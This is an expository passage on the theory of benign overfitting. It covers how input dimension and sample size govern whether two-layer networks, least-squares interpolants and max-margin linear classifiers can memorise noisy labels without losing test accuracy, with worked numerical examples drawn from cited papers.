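# Input dimension, sample size and the memorisation of noisy labels in overparameterised two-layer networks

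## Two-layer networks, noisy labels and random vectors in high dimension

Benign overfitting is the behaviour of a statistical model that reproduces every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases about as well as any model could. Older learning theory gave good reason to expect such a model to predict poorly. Neural networks prompted the question, and mathematicians can prove the most about networks with a single hidden layer, the smallest interesting kind. Nearly all of the proofs require the input to have many more coordinates than there are training examples, often more than the square of that number. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) still describes almost all of the neural-network work as confined to such extremely high-dimensional data. Understanding what this condition does takes some geometry,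 most of it elementary.

### The network and its training

The input is a vector x of d numbers, and d is the input dimension. A two-layer network of width m computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j φ(w_j·x), with j running over the m hidden neurons.

Each neuron takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector w_j and applies a fixed function φ. The network's output f(x) is the sum of the results, weighted by a_j, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The usual φ is the ReLU, max(0, q), which is zero for negative q. Many proofs instead use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative q by a fraction γ, so that every neuron responds to every input. In most of the theory, the a_j stay fixed at ±1/√m and training changes only the w_j.

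That leaves md trainable weights, and the network is overparameterised when md exceeds n, the number of training examples. This can happen even when the input dimension d is low. For example, with d = 20, m = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the network has 200,000 trainable weights, 200 times the number of training examples.

Training starts from random weights whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviation ω, the initialisation scale. Gradient descent then lowers the logistic loss, which is the average over the training examples of log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))), in small repeated steps. The quantity y_i f(x_i), the margin of example i, is positive exactly when the network gets that example right. The loss shrinks as margins grow but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training runs. One step adds to w_j the vector

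(α/n) Σ_i g_i a_j φ′(w_j·x_i) y_i x_i,

where α is the step size and g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))) is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example and close to 0 for a well-fitted one. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs themselves. This is why inner products between inputs matter so much later on: they determine how far a step taken for one example changes the prediction on another.

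A classifier interpolates when it reproduces every training label, meaning that all n margins are positive. An average loss below (log 2)/n is sufficient for this, because each misclassified example adds at least log 2 to the sum of the losses.

### Wrong labels, and what they ought to do

Label noise means that the training label y differs from the true label ỹ for some fraction η of the examples. In the simplest version, each label is flipped independently with probability η. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) allows an adversary to choose which inputs get wrong labels, provided the flipped fraction averages no more than η. With random flips, an example's class doesn't reveal whether its label was flipped. A network that reproduces the wrong label must therefore be responding to the particulars of that input, which is what memorising the label means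 here.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks can memorise random labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and 1,209,866 parameters reached 99.34% accuracy on the random training labels. Its accuracy on the test images was 10.61%, about chance level, compared with 50.51% after training on the true labels. When they randomised only some of the labels, the training error still went to zero, and the test error rose steadily with the fraction of corrupted labels.

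Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on any n distinct points. All its neurons share one direction, and the points are sorted by their projections onto it. Each neuron has a threshold just below one of the points, so it responds only to that point and those above it. The lowest point then depends on one neuron, the next on two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be set in that order, each fitting its own point without changing the fit at earlier ones. This construction works in any dimension, so the dimension conditions in later theorems concern how much fitting noise harms predictions away from the training points, not whether noise can be fitted.

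Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, summarise the textbook expectation that a model with enough capacity to memorise each example will do so and predict badly. The formal guarantees of the time were consistent with this expectation. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is based on how well a class of models can match random ±1 labels. If the class can match all of them, its complexity is about 1 and the resulting bound on test error is vacuous.

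Arpit and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on handwritten digits mixed with noise examples, and found that the networks needed more neurons to reach their best validation performance than they did on clean data. They conjectured that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise examples without interfering with what it learns from the real ones. Their evidence was mixed, since they saw no such relation for random labels on CIFAR-10. But the idea of fitting noise without interference is right, and it can be stated exactly for two-layer networks.

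### Benign, tempered, harmful

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by the limit of a learning method's test error as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to the lowest that any predictor could achieve, catastrophic if it tends to the error of random guessing, and tempered if it tends to a value in between. In a two-class problem, it is convenient to use the clean test error, which is measured on new points against their true labels. If a perfect classifier exists for the true labels, the limits are zero, one half, and a value in between, respectively. If labels are flipped independently with probability η, a clean test error of e corresponds to an error of η + (1 − 2η)e against noisy test labels, which is at least η.

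The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is the standard tempered example. With plenty of data in a fixed dimension, the closest point nearly always belongs to the right class, but its label is flipped with probability η, so the clean test error settles at about η. Mallinar and colleagues also classify ordinary image networks trained to interpolation as tempered.

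Whether overfitting is benign can depend on which limit one takes. Mallinar and colleagues hold d fixed while n grows, whereas most theorems that prove benign overfitting let d grow with n. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of learning problems, in which the dimension, the signal and the noise level may all change with n. Overfitting in the same kind of network could therefore be benign along the path d = n³ and tempered at d = 10. The term "harmful" is used more loosely. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues apply it to any excess error that stays above a positive constant. *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a clean test error of at least 1/8, and neither use implies that the network does no better than chance.

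### The standard data

Proofs need a distribution to be about, and the field has largely settled on one. Pick a true label ỹ = ±1 by a fair coin, draw a random vector z with d independent coordinates of mean zero and variance about one, and set

x = ỹμ + z.

The label is then flipped with probability η. The fixed vector μ is the signal and points in the only direction that carries information about the class. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett allow a fairly broad family of distributions for z, of which standard Gaussian coordinates are a useful example.

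The signal can be tiny next to the noise. If d is a million, the noise vector z has length about 1,000. With Gaussian noise, a signal of length ‖μ‖ = 3 would still let someone who knew μ classify 99.87% of points correctly by the sign of μ·x, because projecting on to μ discards all but one of the million noise directions. The difficulty is finding μ from n examples, some of them mislabelled.

Papers scale this model differently. Karhadkar, George and colleagues write x = √γ ỹv + √(1−γ) ν, where v is a unit vector and ν is noise of length about one (their γ is unrelated to the leaky ReLU). Rescaling so that the noise has length about √d gives the form above with ‖μ‖² = dγ/(1−γ), which is close to γd when γ is small.

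The noise vectors z_i make memorisation possible. Adding c·z_i to a weight vector, for a small constant c, changes its inner product with example i by about c·d, but its inner product with an unrelated point by only about c·√d. When d is a million, the first change is a thousand times the second, so adding a multiple of z_i mostly affects example i. But when this is done for all n examples, the small effects on other points add up.

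### Nearly orthogonal in pairs, and in total

Let z and z′ be independent vectors, each with d standard Gaussian coordinates. The squared length of each is a sum of d squares and has mean d. Vershynin shows in *High-Dimensional Probability* that the length itself is typically within a constant of √d, however large d is. The inner product z·z′ is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and variance one, so its typical size is √d. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of typical size about 1/√d.

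So a single pair of random vectors is close to perpendicular when d is large. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the exact limiting laws for the angles among n such vectors. All the angles tend to 90° together if (log n)/d tends to zero, so d can be much smaller than n. The largest squared cosine is then near 4(log n)/d. For 1,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the closest pair should have a cosine of around 0.16, or an angle of about 81°. Vershynin sets an exercise to prove that the number of vectors with all pairwise cosines below 0.01 can grow exponentially with d.

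Training involves all the examples at once, though. To first order, one step of gradient descent on a leaky ReLU network changes the margin of example k by

(α/n) Σ_i g_i ξ_i y_i y_k (x_i·x_k),

where the factors ξ_i come from the slopes of φ and lie between γ² and 1. The term with i = k is the example's own contribution and is proportional to its squared length, about d. It always pushes the margin up. The other n − 1 terms are interference from the rest of the training set, and they can push either way.

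Ignore the signal for a moment, give every example the same weight, and compare the two. The mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), about 0.8, so each interfering inner product has absolute size around 0.8√d. If all of them happened to push in the same direction, the total would be 0.8(n − 1)√d, or about 0.8·n/√d as a fraction of the example's own d. That is small only when d is far above n². If the signs are random, however, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum of n − 1 of them has a typical size of √(nd). As a fraction of d this is √(n/d), which is small once d is far above n. For n = 1,000 the two calculations give:

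| Input dimension d | Typical cosine of one pair | Interference, absolute values added | Interference, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (= n) | 0.032 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 (= 100n) | 0.0032 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 (= n²) | 0.0010 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 (= 100n²) | 0.0001 | 0.080 | 0.0032 |

At d = 100n, a typical pair of inputs is within a fifth of a degree of perpendicular. If the interference terms have random signs, their sum is a tenth of the example's own term, but their absolute values add up to two and a half times that term. Most proofs use the absolute values because the weights g_i change during training in ways that could stop the terms from cancelling. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether proofs need to do this.

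The signal contributes a term ỹ_iỹ_k‖μ‖² to every inner product x_i·x_k, and these terms do not cancel. Once multiplied by the observed labels, the term has the same sign for all correctly labelled examples i, and that sign is negative when example k is mislabelled. The rest of the training set therefore lowers the margin of a mislabelled example by roughly (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖², and the network can fit the wrong label only if the example's own term, d, outweighs this. So d must also be well above n‖μ‖². Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett impose both requirements in the condition d ≥ C·max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)), where C is a large constant and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The logarithm comes from bounding the inner products of all pairs at once.

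Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, turned the summed requirement into a definition. The smallest squared length among the examples must be at least a constant times n times the largest inner product between any two, with a further factor for examples of unequal length. Their result for linear classifiers needs a constant of 3. By Cai and colleagues' estimate of the largest cosine, pure noise vectors meet this condition when d is at least about 36n² log n, or some 250 million dimensions for a thousand examples. For leaky ReLU networks the constant is 3/γ³, which raises the figure to about 16 billion when γ = 1/2.

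### Random weights against data

A separate fact about high dimension, easily confused with this one, concerns the network's starting weights. Let w be an initial weight vector with independent Gaussian coordinates of mean zero and standard deviation ω, and let x be any fixed input. Then w·x is exactly Gaussian with standard deviation ω‖x‖, as Vershynin derives from the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian. Since w has length about ω√d, the cosine between w and x is again about 1/√d. This calculation does not depend on n or the distribution of the data, so it would hold even for a training set of 50,000 copies of the same photograph. Each copy would be nearly perpendicular to each random weight vector, although the copies would have cosine 1 with one another.

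Zhang and colleagues' one-hidden-layer network has a parameter count that matches an input of 2,352 numbers, a 28-by-28 crop in three colours. At initialisation, a Gaussian weight vector would have a cosine of about 0.02 with any given image. But for 50,000 random vectors in 2,352 dimensions, the absolute inner products of one vector with all the others would add up to about 820 times its squared length. With random signs, the sum would still be about 4.6 times the squared length. Photographs resemble one another far more than random vectors do, so the real figures would be larger. The images would need 2.5 billion numbers each to reach d = n².

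Near-orthogonality to the weights also plays a limited role in the proofs. Each input still activates about half of the neurons at the start, because w·x is equally likely to be positive or negative. After the first step, each weight vector contains a sum of training inputs, so the near-orthogonality is lost. The random start usually has little effect because the initial weights are small. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett require ω√(md) to be no larger than the step size, so that the first update is much larger than the initial weights.

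Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, use separate lemmas for the initial weights and the training data. The lemmas about the weights cover their size and which neurons each example activates. Near-orthogonality depends only on the data. The cosine between any two training inputs is at most a small constant over n² in absolute value, so for any one input, the absolute cosines with all the others sum to less than a constant over n. Their assumptions on signal strength and dimension together require the input dimension d to exceed n⁵, or 10¹⁵ for a thousand examples.

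## 2017 to 2020: double descent and benign overfitting in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, trace the theoretical work on interpolation to a research programme at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in spring 2017. A few months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks could fit random labels without any change to the training settings, even when Gaussian noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels.

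*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training can't simply be confining the networks to a small set of simple functions. Such a set couldn't fit random labels, so its errors would show up on the training set, whereas the networks made errors only on test images. Explicit regularisation, meaning any device added to discourage complicated fits, doesn't explain much of the networks' test accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random cropping and a penalty on large weights and got 89.05% test accuracy. Without either it still got 85.75%, and it fitted the training set perfectly both times. They then looked to linear models for a hint at what else might be involved. In those models, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and stochastic gradient descent ends at one with small norm.

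### Double descent and its axis

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained families of models with increasing numbers of parameters. As the number grew, test error first fell and then rose, as in the textbook bias-variance trade-off. It peaked near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold it fell again, often below its earlier minimum, a pattern they named double descent.

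Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a two-layer model with random, fixed first-layer weights, in which only the output weights are fitted to the data. When they trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the test error peaked at 10,000 hidden features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. They attributed the fall in error beyond this peak to the norm of the output weights. At the peak, only one set of output weights fits the data exactly, and its norm is large. With more features, many sets fit exactly, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, raising the number of features from 40 to 4,000 cut the scaled norm from about 695 to about 159.

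The input dimension does not change along this curve, so the curve is not evidence that high-dimensional inputs make overfitting harmless. Belkin and colleagues also trained every layer of a two-layer network on 4,000 digit images of 784 pixels each. With ten outputs, the threshold lies at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. They widened the network well past that while d/n stayed at 0.2. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) still plots the curve against the number of parameters, for models that generate images. Double descent in the width m is therefore compatible with any value of d/n, including values far below one.

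Linear regression has one weight per input coordinate, so the number of parameters equals the input dimension d. Along with random features and kernel methods, it is one of the few settings in which theorists have rigorously derived the double descent curve. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory as still elusive.

### Inputs with no preferred direction

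Suppose the labels are real numbers, y_i = β·x_i + ξ_i, where β is an unknown vector with squared length r² and the noise ξ_i has variance σ². This noise replaces the flipped labels. Suppose also the coordinates of each input are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Such inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction.

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce all the labels. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, finds the shortest of them, because every update is a linear combination of the training inputs and the shortest interpolating vector is the only one that is such a combination. The natural measure of its quality is the excess risk, the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of β on new inputs.

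Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, computed the excess risk as d and n grow together. If γ is the limit of d/n (unrelated to the slope of the leaky ReLU) and γ > 1, it tends to

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The first term, r²(1 − n/d), is the part of the signal that the fit misses. The fitted weights lie in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, and projecting β onto a random n-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space keeps, on average, a fraction n/d of its squared length.

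The second term is the excess risk from fitting noise, which is easiest to see by adding the training examples one at a time. To fit a new label without spoiling the n earlier fits, the weights must move perpendicular to all the earlier inputs. The perpendicular part of the new input has squared length about d − n, and the shorter it is, the further the weights must move. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, used this argument to estimate that each additional example adds about σ²d/(d − n)² to the excess risk. With d = 1,000, the first example adds about 0.001σ², the next example after 900 adds about 0.1σ², and the next after 990 adds about 10σ². These increases add up to σ²n/(d − n), which is the second term.

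Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had already found the same peak with a different analysis. They showed that the error noise adds along each principal direction of the training inputs is inversely proportional to the inputs' variance in that direction. Noise adds no error in directions where the training inputs don't vary, because gradient descent never changes the weights there. The harm comes from directions with small but nonzero variance, which are plentiful only when d is close to n.

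For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives:

| d/n | Signal lost | Damage from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

Predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of 5. The excess risk of interpolation is about twice that at d/n = 1.1, equal to it at 1.25 and lowest near 1.81. As the ratio grows further, the noise becomes harmless, but the model also recovers less of the signal, and by d = 100n it is barely distinguishable from one that predicts zero. If r² is no larger than σ², interpolation is worse than predicting zero at every ratio above one. With ten times as many examples as dimensions, ordinary least squares has an excess risk of only 0.11.

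So overfitting is never benign here, however large d becomes. Hastie and colleagues also showed that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights and doesn't interpolate, beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio if the penalty is well chosen. (A classifier is more forgiving of a shrunken signal, because it needs only the sign of its output.)

Nakkiran applied the same formula with d fixed at 1,000 and n growing. With r² = 1 and σ = 0.1, the excess risk falls to 0.19 at 900 examples, but adding more data then makes the model worse until n reaches 1,000. The risk is back to about 1 at 990 examples, no better than predicting zero, and diverges at 1,000. It falls to 0.01 by 2,000.

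Noise does little damage in linear regression once d is much larger than n, whereas most proofs for networks need d to be at least of order n². With a thousand examples and d = 100n, the interference between examples is still too large if one adds up the absolute values of their inner products. But the minimum-norm solution depends on the whole matrix of inner products, including their signs. Random-matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of that matrix, divided by d, between (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))², or 0.81 and 1.21 here. For least squares, that is close enough to having perpendicular inputs. The closed formula for the solution accounts for the cancellation between positive and negative terms, which a proof about a neural network has to establish step by step.

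### Strong and weak directions

The isotropic model loses its signal because β is spread over d directions, none of which stands out. Hastie and colleagues also studied inputs in which every coordinate is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. Each added coordinate then gives more information about them. For natural parameter choices, the excess risk keeps falling as d/n grows, and at large ratios no ridge penalty improves on interpolation. Such inputs have a few high-variance directions, which contain the signal, and many low-variance ones.

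Bartlett and colleagues worked out in general which patterns of variance make overfitting benign. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the variances of the input along its principal directions, in other words the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they measured how many the rest amount to in two ways:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

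These are effective ranks (r_k is unrelated to the signal size r²). If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Otherwise both are smaller than that number, and r_k is smaller than R_k. For example, 100 directions of variance 1 followed by 10,000 of variance 0.01 give r_0 = 200 and R_0 ≈ 396.

The index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. It marks the point where the remaining directions are numerous and even enough, compared with the n examples, to absorb noise. If k* is larger than a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ², and overfitting isn't benign. Otherwise the contribution of the noise is, up to constant factors in both directions,

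σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first part is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy examples. The second is the error from using the weak directions to fit the remaining noise.

The mechanism is easiest to follow when there are k strong directions of variance 1 and t weak ones of variance ε, so that d = k + t. Consider any choice of weights on the strong directions. It leaves a residual on each training example, which the weak directions must fit. If t is far above n, the weak parts of the n inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, with squared lengths of about tε. Fitting the residuals therefore takes weights whose squared length is about the sum of the squared residuals divided by tε. The minimum-norm solution minimises the total squared length, and so chooses its strong weights to minimise

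(squared length of the strong weights) + (sum of squared residuals)/(tε).

This is ridge regression on the strong directions with penalty tε, with the weak directions acting as an implicit regulariser. The penalty multiplies each strong coefficient by about n/(n + tε), so the estimate keeps most of the signal if tε is far below n.

The weights on the weak directions fit the noise, and their squared length is about nσ²/(tε). A new input has variance ε along each weak direction, so the noise adds about ε · nσ²/(tε) = σ²n/t to the expected squared error of its prediction. Making the weak directions weaker doesn't reduce this error, because the squared length of the weights grows in proportion. The error is small only when t, the number of weak directions, is far above n.

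With n = 1,000, k = 10, t = 100,000 and ε = 0.001, the penalty tε is 100, so the fit keeps about 91% of each strong coefficient and loses under 1% of the signal's squared size. The noise adds about 0.01σ² to the test error through the strong directions and another 0.01σ² through the weak ones, so the model fits every noisy label with almost no increase in test error. If the weak directions also had variance 1, the penalty would be 100,000 and the fit would keep only 1% of each coefficient. With 2,000 weak directions instead of 100,000, fitting the noise would add about σ² to the test error regardless of ε, by the isotropic formula applied to the weak directions alone. Overfitting is benign in this model when k and tε are both far below n and t is far above n.

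Bartlett and colleagues concluded from such examples that benign overfitting is rare when the input distribution is fixed and has infinitely many dimensions. Among variances that decay like k^−α (log k)^−β, only those with α = 1 and β > 1 give it, where the decay is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. The requirement is much looser when the dimension d is finite and grows with n. The variances of the original directions can then even decay exponentially, provided that every direction also has a small amount of isotropic noise. In that case, overfitting is benign if d/n tends to infinity and the total variance of the added noise, T, is far below n but not exponentially small. The lower limit on T keeps k* small relative to n. With exponential decay, a direction counts as strong until its variance drops to about T/n, so k* grows like log(n/T).

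Their upper bound on the lost signal requires r_0, the total variance relative to the strongest direction, to be far below n. Later work refined this by accounting for the direction of β. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions now known to be both necessary and sufficient. These keep the two noise terms and add two conditions on the signal. The part of β in the weak directions must contribute almost nothing to the label, and the total weak variance must be far below n, allowing for the size of the part of β in the strong directions.

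Adding input dimensions can prevent benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* gives an example of two inputs that each allow benign overfitting alone but leave an error that doesn't vanish when the model receives both.

### Other norms and other distributions

The 2019 theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, which isn't true of the features a neural network computes. It also covers only the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the one gradient descent finds. Other training methods can find different solutions. In some regimes, for example, Adam finds the interpolating solution whose largest coefficient is smallest.

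*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extended the theory to solutions that minimise the ℓp norm, (Σ_j |w_j|^p)^{1/p}, for any p > 1. It assumes inputs with independent coordinates whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to constants, whereas earlier results for non-Euclidean norms relied almost entirely on exactly Gaussian inputs. For p = 2, and with the signal confined to the strong directions, the conditions reduce to tε far below n and t far above n, as before. For p ≥ 2, t still only needs to be far above n, up to logarithms, but ε must be smaller.

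For p < 2, their conditions on the number of weak directions, t, become much stricter. With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, t must be far above n^{q/2}, which is n² for p = 4/3 and n^5.5 for p = 1.1. These norms favour weight vectors with a few large entries, which spread the noise less evenly. The n² here arises for a different reason from the n² in the network proofs.

The result breaks down at p = 1. For Gaussian inputs, Su, Li and Liu (2026) showed in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* that the effect of the noise still fades, but only in proportion to 1/log(t/n), compared with n/t for the Euclidean norm. Barzilai and Shamir then replaced the Gaussian coordinates with ones that are +s or −s with equal probability, apart from a single strong coordinate that is ±1. With the true signal set to zero and a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1 solution is at least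 (σ² log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, and this lower bound grows with the number of examples.

The failure occurs because the dimension is so large. Once d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, nearly every pattern of n signs is likely to appear among the weak coordinates. The smallest coefficient norm needed to fit a set of residuals then depends only on the largest residual, so the solution sets its strong coefficient to keep the largest residual small rather than the average one. A few extreme noise values can therefore determine the whole fit. With 20 examples, the threshold is about 42 million dimensions, and increasing d further doesn't help.

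## 2020 to 2021: linear classifiers that memorise flipped labels

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, so only the direction of w matters. The shrinkage that makes regression on isotropic inputs inaccurate at large d therefore need not harm classification.

Theorists mostly studied the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector w satisfying y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every training example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if some linear classifier fits all the labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. Unlike the least-squares solution, the max-margin classifier has no general formula in terms of the data. A simpler classifier that does have one shows how a flipped label can be memorised with little harm to test accuracy.

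### The averaging classifier

The averaging classifier is w = Σ_i y_i x_i, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its observed label. It has the same direction as the first step of gradient descent from zero, when every example has equal weight. Suppose the data follow the standard model, x = ỹμ + z with Gaussian z, and a fraction η of the labels are flipped. Each correct label then contributes +μ to the sum and each flipped label −μ, so

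w = (1 − 2η)nμ + Σ_i y_i z_i.

The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has length about √(nd).

For a training example k with a flipped label, the margin is

y_k w·x_k ≈ d − (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖², give or take about √(nd).

The average reproduces an example's wrong label when that example's own term, d, outweighs the contribution of the rest of the training set, as in a gradient step on a network. This happens once d is well above both n‖μ‖² and n.

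A new point has no term of its own in the sum. Its margin against the true label is about (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖², plus random interference of size about √(nd). The prediction is reliable when n‖μ‖² is well above √(nd), which means that d is well below n‖μ‖⁴. So the average memorises flipped labels and still predicts well when

n‖μ‖² ≪ d ≪ n‖μ‖⁴.

The upper end of the range is ‖μ‖² times the lower end, so the range exists only if the signal is strong enough for ‖μ‖² to be well above one.

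With n = 100, ten flipped labels and ‖μ‖² = 200, the range runs from 20,000 to 4,000,000, and the signal term is (90 − 10) × 200 = 16,000. At d = 2,000, a flipped example has a margin of about 2,000 − 16,000 = −14,000, with fluctuations of about 1,200. The average predicts the original label for all ten flipped examples, so it has memorised none of them. It makes essentially no errors on new points, because the signal term is 13 times the standard deviation of the interference.

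At d = 100,000, the margin of a flipped example is about 84,000, with fluctuations of about 3,400, so the average fits all ten. For a new point, the interference has standard deviation ‖w‖ = √(80² × 200 + 100 × 100,000) ≈ 3,360. The signal is 4.76 times that, so the error rate is about one in a million. At d = 10⁸, the margins of the flipped examples are close to 10⁸, but the interference on a new point has a standard deviation of about 100,000 against a signal of 16,000, so the average is wrong about 44% of the time.

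The vector w can classify accurately even when its direction is far from that of μ. At d = 100,000, the average makes an angle of about 70° with μ. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, compare this to a majority vote. If 100 experts are each independently right with probability 3/4, the vote is still over 95% accurate after someone reverses the votes of 25 of them.

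### Chatterji and Long's theorem

Chatterji and Long proved a similar result for the max-margin classifier. Their noise vectors can have any independent coordinates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and an adversary may decide which regions of the input space get wrong labels, up to a total probability of η. For a large constant C, they assume η ≤ 1/C, ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ), and

d ≥ C·max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)),

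where δ is again the probability of failure. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett later imposed the same condition on d for two-layer networks. Under these assumptions, the max-margin classifier fits every training label, and its error against noisy test labels is at most η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d) for some constant c.

The proof follows gradient descent on the exponential loss, exp(−y_i w·x_i), which leads to the same solution as the logistic loss. Each step adds to w the sum of the vectors y_i x_i, weighted by the examples' current losses. If the losses were all equal, every step would add a multiple of the average of these vectors. Chatterji and Long showed by induction over the steps that the largest loss never exceeds a constant multiple of the smallest, so a flipped example, though hard to fit, can't keep a loss large enough to dominate the updates.

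Suppose the loss of example 1 has reached several times that of example 2. In the next step, each example's own term reduces its loss at a rate of about d times its current loss, so the loss of example 1 falls faster. The other examples can work against this. By the induction hypothesis, their total effect is at most a constant times n times the loss of example 2, multiplied by the largest inner product between two inputs, which is about ‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ)). The gap therefore closes if

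d ≥ C·n(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ))).

The part with ‖μ‖² gives the requirement d ≥ C·n‖μ‖². Squaring the other part gives a constant times n² log(n/δ), where the n² again comes from adding up absolute values.

Once the losses are comparable, the correct examples outweigh the flipped ones in the gradient, since the flipped examples are few and none has a disproportionate weight. The component of w along μ therefore grows at every step.

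Chatterji and Long suspected that the n² log(n/δ) requirement could be improved and identified the argument about the ratio of losses as the bottleneck. Their simulations support this. With n = 100 and dimensions from 100 to 3,000, all below n² = 10,000, the max-margin classifier fitted every label in every run. The coordinates were ±1, and only s of them carried information about the class. With s fixed at 50, the test error eventually rose as d grew. When s grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65, the error approached the noise level, but when s grew like √d, it stayed constant. Since ‖μ‖² is proportional to s, this agrees with a limit at d ≈ ‖μ‖⁴ for fixed n.

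The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the example above. With n = 100, the condition requires d to be at least 46,000 even if C = 1 and δ is ignored. But ‖μ‖⁴ is only 40,000, so the exponent ‖μ‖⁴/d is below one. The theorem is informative when the signal grows with n. If d is proportional to n^(2+ρ) and ‖μ‖² to n^(1+λ), with λ < ρ < 2λ, the error exceeds η by at most exp(−c·n^(2λ−ρ)).

### When every example is a support vector

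The max-margin solution is a combination w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i with nonnegative weights α_i. A weight can be positive only if example i is a support vector, meaning that its margin is exactly one. In low dimensions, most examples have larger margins and no influence on the solution. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, found that in high dimensions every example tends to become a support vector. Every margin then equals one, so w·x_i = y_i for every i, and the max-margin classifier is the minimum-norm least-squares solution for the ±1 labels, which has an explicit formula.

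Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, for standard Gaussian inputs and any labels fixed in advance, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n if d > 10n log n + n − 1. For a thousand examples, this threshold is about 70,000 dimensions, whereas n² log n is about 6.9 million.

*On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives a condition for every training example to be a support vector. Let m_i be the margin that example i gets from the minimum-norm solution that interpolates the other n − 1 labels. Every example is a support vector exactly when m_i < 1 for all i. If m_i is above one, interpolating example i as well would require lowering its margin to one, which a max-margin solution never does. The weight of example i in the solution that interpolates all n labels is (1 − m_i) divided by the squared length of the part of x_i perpendicular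 to all the other inputs. That squared length is about d − n.

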